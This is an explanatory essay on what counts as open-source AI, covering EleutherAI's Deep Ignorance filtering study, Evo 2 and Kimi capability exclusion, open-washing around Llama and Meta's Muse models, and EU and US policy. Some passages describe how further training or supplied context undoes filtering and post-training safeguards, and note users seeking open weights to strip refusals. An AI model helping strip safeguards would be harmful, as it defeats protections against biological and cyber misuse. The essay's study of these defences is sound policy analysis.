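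The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained a baseline model on the whole collection and the other models on the same collection after a filter had removed documents related to biological threats. They kept everything else the same, so they could attribute any difference to the filter. To avoid handling dangerous information, they tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

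The filter searched for 6,178 technical terms. A strong version removed every document that contained two or more of them, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a short final stage. A weaker version sent the suspect documents in the final stage to a small classifier and removed 4.96% of that stage. It was still crude, and its removals included a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament.

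On multiple-choice questions chosen because they were hard to guess, the baseline model scored 43% and the strongly filtered model 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Without the list of answers, the baseline scored 36% and the filtered model 24%, which is about chance. Filtering lowered the average score on general tests by only half a percentage point.

The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models further on biology papers related to weapons. After 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, the filtered models still had less hazardous knowledge than the untouched baseline. Safeguards added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They think attackers may have more trouble finding good data, since making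 the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. If they are right, keeping hazardous data private helps protect models that were never trained on it.

Filtering gave no real protection when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The filtered models then did nearly as well as the baseline. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, helped. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the information and trained the model further.

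In 2025 the researchers played down the problem, reasoning that anyone who could find the right passage could simply read it. But Kyle O'Brien (2026), who co-led the study, wrote in autumn 2026 that the paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, because he had been thinking of the chatbots of the time. AI agents now help him a great deal with work he already knows how to do, so he expects they could help attackers too. He still supports open models, but wants their developers to invest urgently in safeguards that are harder to remove.

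### What the researchers withheld

Deep Ignorance may be an example of an open release that withholds dangerous training data. The researchers published their models and code, but wrote that out of caution they would not release "our dataset of filtered pretraining data". This could mean the documents that the filter removed or the documents that were left. It more likely means the removed documents, because the paper's appendix on "filtered documents" describes only those, and because they give more reason for caution. Elsewhere, though, the researchers use "filtered datasets" for what remained.

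Either way, the documents themselves are public. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes the original data for both stages of training, about 410 million and 89 million documents, which it labels unfiltered. The researchers held back a sorted version of data they had already published. The removed documents are still in the public sets, mixed in with everything else.

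The baseline model was trained on the removed documents, so publishing them matters for whether the baseline is open. Because the strongly filtered model was not trained on them, a developer could keep them private without withholding anything that went into that model. Someone rebuilding it would need to know which documents remained, but could work this out from an adequate description or the filtering code. Deep Ignorance is therefore an example of excluding hazardous data from training, and tells us little about whether a developer may train on such data and then withhold it.

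EleutherAI could be relatively transparent in its *Deep Ignorance* study partly because it was filtering a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, according to the group's blog post. A developer with hazardous documents could not responsibly publish the original collection or a baseline model trained on it. The developer could still release a filtered model and all the data it was trained on, but outsiders would find it harder to check how much the filter had achieved.

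### Exclusion in Evo 2 and Kimi

Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs, the units of genetic code, but its developers left out viruses that infect humans. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the exclusion more broadly, as covering viruses that infect any eukaryote, and report that it made Evo 2 poor at predicting the fitness of human viruses. The developers released the weights, code and training dataset, so even people who want all training data published have little to object to. Later training can restore some of the excluded capability, so exclusion reduces the danger of releasing a model but does not eliminate it.

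Removing dangerous material from a model's training may work less well for hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before a planned release of the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and practice tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these measures. It was still better at this than Moonshot's previous model.

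Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. This policy is based on marginal risk. If the limit includes closed models, the policy would still allow Moonshot to give everyone an ability that other companies currently offer only to customers they can monitor and cut off.

### Whether withholding data makes a release safer

Even if OSI lets the developer withhold the virus experiments, the developer must still release the weights trained on them. A developer who leaves the experiments out of training doesn't need an exception. The OSAID's flexibility about data therefore does little to reduce the danger from the model itself.

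Withholding the data still has some value, because models don't remember their training data perfectly and the original measurements could help someone train a more dangerous model. The exception makes most sense for a model that has to learn from hazardous examples but reveals little about them, such as a classifier that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences and only returns a warning. Releasing its weights would help small DNA companies screen their orders, although an attacker could also use the weights to look for dangerous sequences that the classifier misses.

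Developers who exclude harmful data face a different problem when releasing their code, because a detailed filter can point people towards dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues blanked out the criteria in some of the prompts they used to build their own filter. They also found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how. Some of this secrecy is probably commercial. A developer who kept its filter private would lose the open source label, even though excluding the data had made its model safer.

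The table applies three tests to these choices, assuming that the developer releases everything else on suitable terms. The FSF's column extends its published principles to cases the FSF has not ruled on.

| What the developer does | OSAID 1.0 | Release of all training data | FSF's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes hazardous data from training | Passes | Passes | Free |
| Trains on hazardous data and withholds it | Passes if the law forbids sharing it and the description is detailed enough; unclear if sharing is lawful | Fails | Nonfree, though using the model might be excusable |
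| Withholds the weights | Fails | Passes on data alone, but the strict critics want the data as well as the weights | Probably nonfree, because users cannot run or adapt the trained model |
| Withholds the filtering code | Fails | Passes on data alone, if the developer publishes the filtered dataset | Nonfree, because the scripts that process the data must be free |

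## Open-washing and the rival labels for partial releases

A developer who withholds data, code or even weights can still call a model open source, because no general law reserves the term for systems that meet OSI's definition. Critics call it open-washing when a developer describes a release as open to gain the credit or legal benefits without releasing what the name implies.

"Open-washing" can refer to a release that lacks components people need to study or change the model, or to one whose licence forbids some people or purposes. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, use the word for restrictive licences marketed as open source, while others use it mainly for missing information. Meta's Llama models lack some of these components and also have restrictive licences.

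### Llama and its licence

Meta launched Llama 2 as open source in July 2023, releasing the weights and architecture but keeping the training data private. The Verge reported in October 2024 that Meta cited safety concerns for withholding the data, while critics suspected that it wanted to limit its legal liability and protect its competitive advantage. SiliconANGLE (2024) also pointed to legal risk, noting that publishers and authors were suing Meta over copyrighted material in the data. All of these motives could be real, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

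The licence limits commercial use. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the launch that any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta kept the threshold in later versions, including the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. Users are counted for the calendar month before the version's release, so the clause doesn't apply to a start-up that passes the threshold afterwards. It will affect few developers, but they include Meta's main rivals.

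Users must also follow an acceptable-use policy. Researchers and government agencies whose work the licence or policy prohibits can write to Meta, which promises in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* to consider requests case by case. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also denies individuals and companies based in the European Union rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. They may still use products that other companies build on these models.

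Meta defends calling its models open source by pointing to what its releases let people do. Fortune reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued at the Llama 2 launch that open source speeds up innovation by giving far more developers access to new technology. Developers did build a great deal on Llama. Meta also told The Verge in 2024 that there was no single definition of open source AI, and that older definitions didn't capture the complexity of current models.

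The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had already rejected the label on other grounds in 2023. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* cited the Open Source Definition for software, which bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups (point 5) or fields of endeavour (point 6). The user threshold breaks point 5 and the acceptable-use policy breaks point 6. OSI accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Two years later, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, OSI added that the OSAID isn't needed to reach this conclusion, because the licence already fails the older definition.

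OSI's argument is stronger. People have agreed for decades that an open source licence can't exclude competitors, though Meta is right that they disagree about what counts as source for a model. Being useful to developers doesn't make a model open source either, since plenty of proprietary software is useful to them.

### Why a ban on harmful uses also fails

It seems strange that OSI treats a ban on making weapons, which protects the public, the same way as the user threshold that protects Meta's business. The BigScience collaboration, which released BLOOM under terms like the weapons ban, had no rivals to shut out.

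OSI's reason is that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out to be good. The Linux kernel's licence allows use in any field, so engineers could put the kernel in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. Meta's policy restricts work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, which could rule out an addiction researcher or an engineer who protects a power station. Even requiring users to obey the law causes problems, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust.

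This argument works well against broad bans. It is weaker against a ban on building biological weapons, because it is hard to imagine that use becoming beneficial. But the developer or a court would still have to decide whether a vaccine laboratory that studies how a virus spreads has violated the ban. The freedom to use a system for any purpose means that users don't have to ask permission. A developer may reasonably think that preventing an epidemic matters more than this freedom, but should then call the release something other than open source.

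These bans also probably prevent little harm. The prospect of breaching a contract won't deter someone planning a biological attack, and a developer usually can't see what people do with weights on their own computers. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published their rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. A ban does still give a developer grounds to act against a company that openly sells a harmful product.

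### What Meta releases in 2026

Meta has since fixed the licence of one model and the label of another. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. The licence is Apache 2.0, an ordinary open source licence with no user threshold or list of banned uses. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

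The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing for American open source AI. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and presented Meta's models as an answer to Chinese ones. *Zuckerberg AI*, an article carried in Jewish World Review, counted at least 16 uses of "open source" in the essay and noted that people who download Muse Glimmer don't get everything that went into it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) also called the model open source. Its licence would satisfy OSI, but the release as a whole would not because components are missing.

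In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta's own licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but evidently not all, use the model for free. In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) treated the release as a partial return to openness. The terms are less free than Muse Glimmer's, but Meta labels the model more accurately, as open-weight.

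Meta keeps a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons. Since Meta doesn't present Muse Wonder as open, nobody has to decide whether a system withheld for those reasons could still be called open.

### How widespread the problem is

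Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse measured open-washing in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024). They graded more than 45 text or image generators as closed, partial or open on each of 14 dimensions, including training data, code, weights, documentation, licensing and means of access. They published the evidence so that anyone could check a grade and appeal against it. Many systems that their developers called open source were open-weight at best, and many developers withheld information about their training data.

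Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that this would matter more once the EU's AI Act gave open source models legal exemptions. If regulators looked at a single feature, such as the licence, a company could open that feature, keep everything else closed and escape scrutiny. They concluded that many companies were already trying to escape scrutiny. Their grades are good evidence of what companies withheld but weaker evidence of why, since a company that withheld components for fear of copyright claims would get the same grade as one that withheld them for fear of helping terrorists.

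*MusGO* (Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to 16 models that generate music. Eleven were fully open about how their developers trained them, but only Stable Audio Open was fully open about its training data. Record companies and composers own much of the music used for training, so many of these developers probably couldn't have published their data. Withholding a dataset is open-washing only if the developer claims a label that requires its release.

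### Whether openness shares out power

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argue more broadly in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that even a complete release leaves power with the few companies that control computing resources, data and distribution. A university that receives every file behind a large model still can't afford to train the next one. Large companies may even gain from openness, because outsiders improve their tools for free and get used to using them.

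Meta says that Muse Spark Open can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, but training a model of that size takes a data centre. Three of the four places where Meta offers the weights belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) similarly argue that a licence may permit modification even though most people cannot afford the computing it requires.

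This is a strong objection to the claim that open models will make AI democratic. It doesn't help decide which models are open source, because it applies as much to OLMo, whose developer publishes its data, as to Llama. Open source licences grant the same freedoms to everyone, including people who lack the money to use them.

People who run open models at home seem to understand all this. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own hardware. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted the posts by topic with software, and closely read a sample of the discussions.

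Some members who were purists about the term wanted weights, code and data, so that anyone could rebuild the model. Other purists thought code for running the model was enough, since open source software has never had to include every icon or image. The members whom Lee and colleagues call pragmatists cared more about what they could do with a release. They knew Meta had withheld the data and restricted the licence, but they couldn't afford to retrain a large model anyway and would never have 700 million users.

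Members also did a lot with partial releases. One shared a modified model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to train larger versions, so others donated computing time and trained them. Another ran a model locally for therapy work so that patients' information stayed private. Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should be more precise about open-washing, because these users were not deceived.

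That is a fair correction, but it applies to only one kind of audience. Forum members are enthusiasts who read licences out of interest, while a legislator or a hospital manager may accept the label "open source" without checking it. The study doesn't refute Widder, West and Whittaker either. Running a model privately gives people some independence from large companies, but forum members complained that only those companies could afford to build good models.

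Forum members thought misuse was a small risk, and many wanted open weights so that they could remove a model's refusals. Users' satisfaction with a release is therefore good evidence that it is useful, but not that it is safe.

### Whether a safety exception would invite open-washing

If OSI clarified its definition to let developers withhold lawful data because it is dangerous, a company that trained on pirated books could withhold its training data by claiming that it contained hazardous chemistry. Outsiders couldn't disprove the claim without seeing the data. Privacy claims are easier to judge, since everyone knows that hospital scans contain personal information.

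The Llama dispute shows that this worry is realistic. Meta had both a safety explanation and a commercial reason for withholding its data, and nothing it published let anyone tell how much each one mattered. Many companies with ordinary commercial secrets would probably use an exception that depended only on the developer's word.

A developer could make its claim easier to check in several ways:

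- **Narrow withholding.** The developer publishes everything except the hazardous files and says how many there are, what kind of material they contain and which danger they pose. A company that withholds 300 virology experiments is easier to believe than one that withholds its whole dataset.
- **Outside inspection.** Independent experts examine the files under a duty of secrecy and publish their conclusion. They should also check a random sample of the remaining withheld material, so that the developer can't show them only the worst examples.
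- **A digital fingerprint.** The developer publishes a short code computed from the files at the time of release. Inspectors can later confirm that they have received the same files, although the code can't prove that the developer trained on them.
- **A comparison of models.** The developer trains two small models, one with the files and one without, and lets evaluators test both for dangerous knowledge, much as the *Deep Ignorance* researchers did with their filter.

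The comparison could backfire on a developer that wants to publish its weights, because if the files make a model much more dangerous, that is also an argument against releasing the weights. If the files make no difference, the developer needs another reason to withhold them, such as that they contain laboratory instructions a person could follow directly.

None of these checks would reveal a developer's motive, and a company might withhold dangerous files mainly to hinder its rivals. That matters less if the company withholds only what inspectors agree is dangerous, because the public is protected whatever the motive. Inspection costs money, though, and a small research group might find it simpler to give up the label.

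### Several classes or one threshold

Much of the pressure for exceptions comes from having a single label to win or lose. The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation supports, offers three classes instead. Its authors divide a model into code, data and documentation, and place it according to which components the developer has released under open licences:

- **Class III, Open Model,** requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation.
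- **Class II, Open Tooling,** adds the code for training, testing and running the model.
- **Class I, Open Science,** adds the training data and a full account of the research.

DeepSeek R1 came with weights and a description of its training methods but no training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was a Class III model in January 2025. Llama should fall outside even that class because its licence isn't open. The framework therefore allows missing components but not use restrictions.

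The developer with the unpublished virus experiments could release the weights and all the code but not the data, and claim Class II without having to prove that the experiments were dangerous. The OSAID falls roughly between Class II and Class I.

The Open Source Initiative replies that open source is a "binary gate threshold", meaning that a release either meets the minimum or does not. Linux and the BSD operating systems have very different licences, but both are open source because both meet the minimum. People can ask for more than that, and the Initiative accepts that other organisations may add their own requirements, as the Digital Public Goods Standard does.

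A threshold is useful to a buyer or official who needs a quick answer. Grades tell them more, but a good average can hide a critical gap. MusGO's ranking counts code, data and weights double for this reason, and the MusGO paper warns against reducing openness to a single score. The two approaches are fairly compatible, since OSI can protect the term "open source" while a framework describes the models that don't qualify. Problems arise when a company advertises a Class III model as open source.

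### Where European law draws the line

The EU's AI Act gives developers a financial reason to call their models open source. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. The Act exempts developers from both duties if they release the model under a free and open source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use.

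Batlle-Roca and colleagues note that this list doesn't include training data. A developer can therefore keep all its data private, for safety or any other reason, and still qualify. Muse Glimmer would probably be exempt if Meta publishes the required information, even though it fails the OSAID. This is close to what Liesenfeld and Dingemanse feared, because the test depends largely on the licence and the weights.

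Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. These summaries reveal something about private data, but their quality varies. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an outside assessment of Meta's summary for the original Muse Spark, rated the document itself at about 72% for transparency and 48% for usefulness.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce serious dangers, however open the release. The Act thus handles danger separately from openness. A developer loses the exemption because its model is powerful, whether or not it withholds a hazardous dataset.

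Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the terms that disqualify a licence include limits based on a company's number of users, such as Llama's 700 million threshold. The Commission and OSI agree on this point, although the Commission asks for far less data. A licence that banned only weapons work would be harder to judge under the Act, which requires a licence to allow "usage" but does not specify that this must cover every purpose.

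### Why American officials say "open-weight"

American policy has mostly avoided the argument over what to call "open source". In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported on powerful models with "widely available model weights", a phrase from a 2023 executive order. It advised the government to monitor the risks of these models but not to restrict them yet. The NTIA was studying the effects of letting anyone download a model, which depend more on the weights than on the training data.

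The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged "open-source and open-weight" AI without distinguishing between the two. It described both as models that developers make freely available for anyone to download and modify, and it left developers to decide whether to release them.

The terms were still used inconsistently in 2026. Journalists and Hugging Face called Muse Glimmer open source in August, while Meta chose "open-weight" for Muse Spark Open in October. "Open-weight" means that people can download the weights. It does not settle whether the training data is part of the source, whether the licence excludes anyone, or whether the developer had a good reason for withholding components. A developer that withholds hazardous data can truthfully use the term without asking OSI for an exception or proving the danger to anyone.
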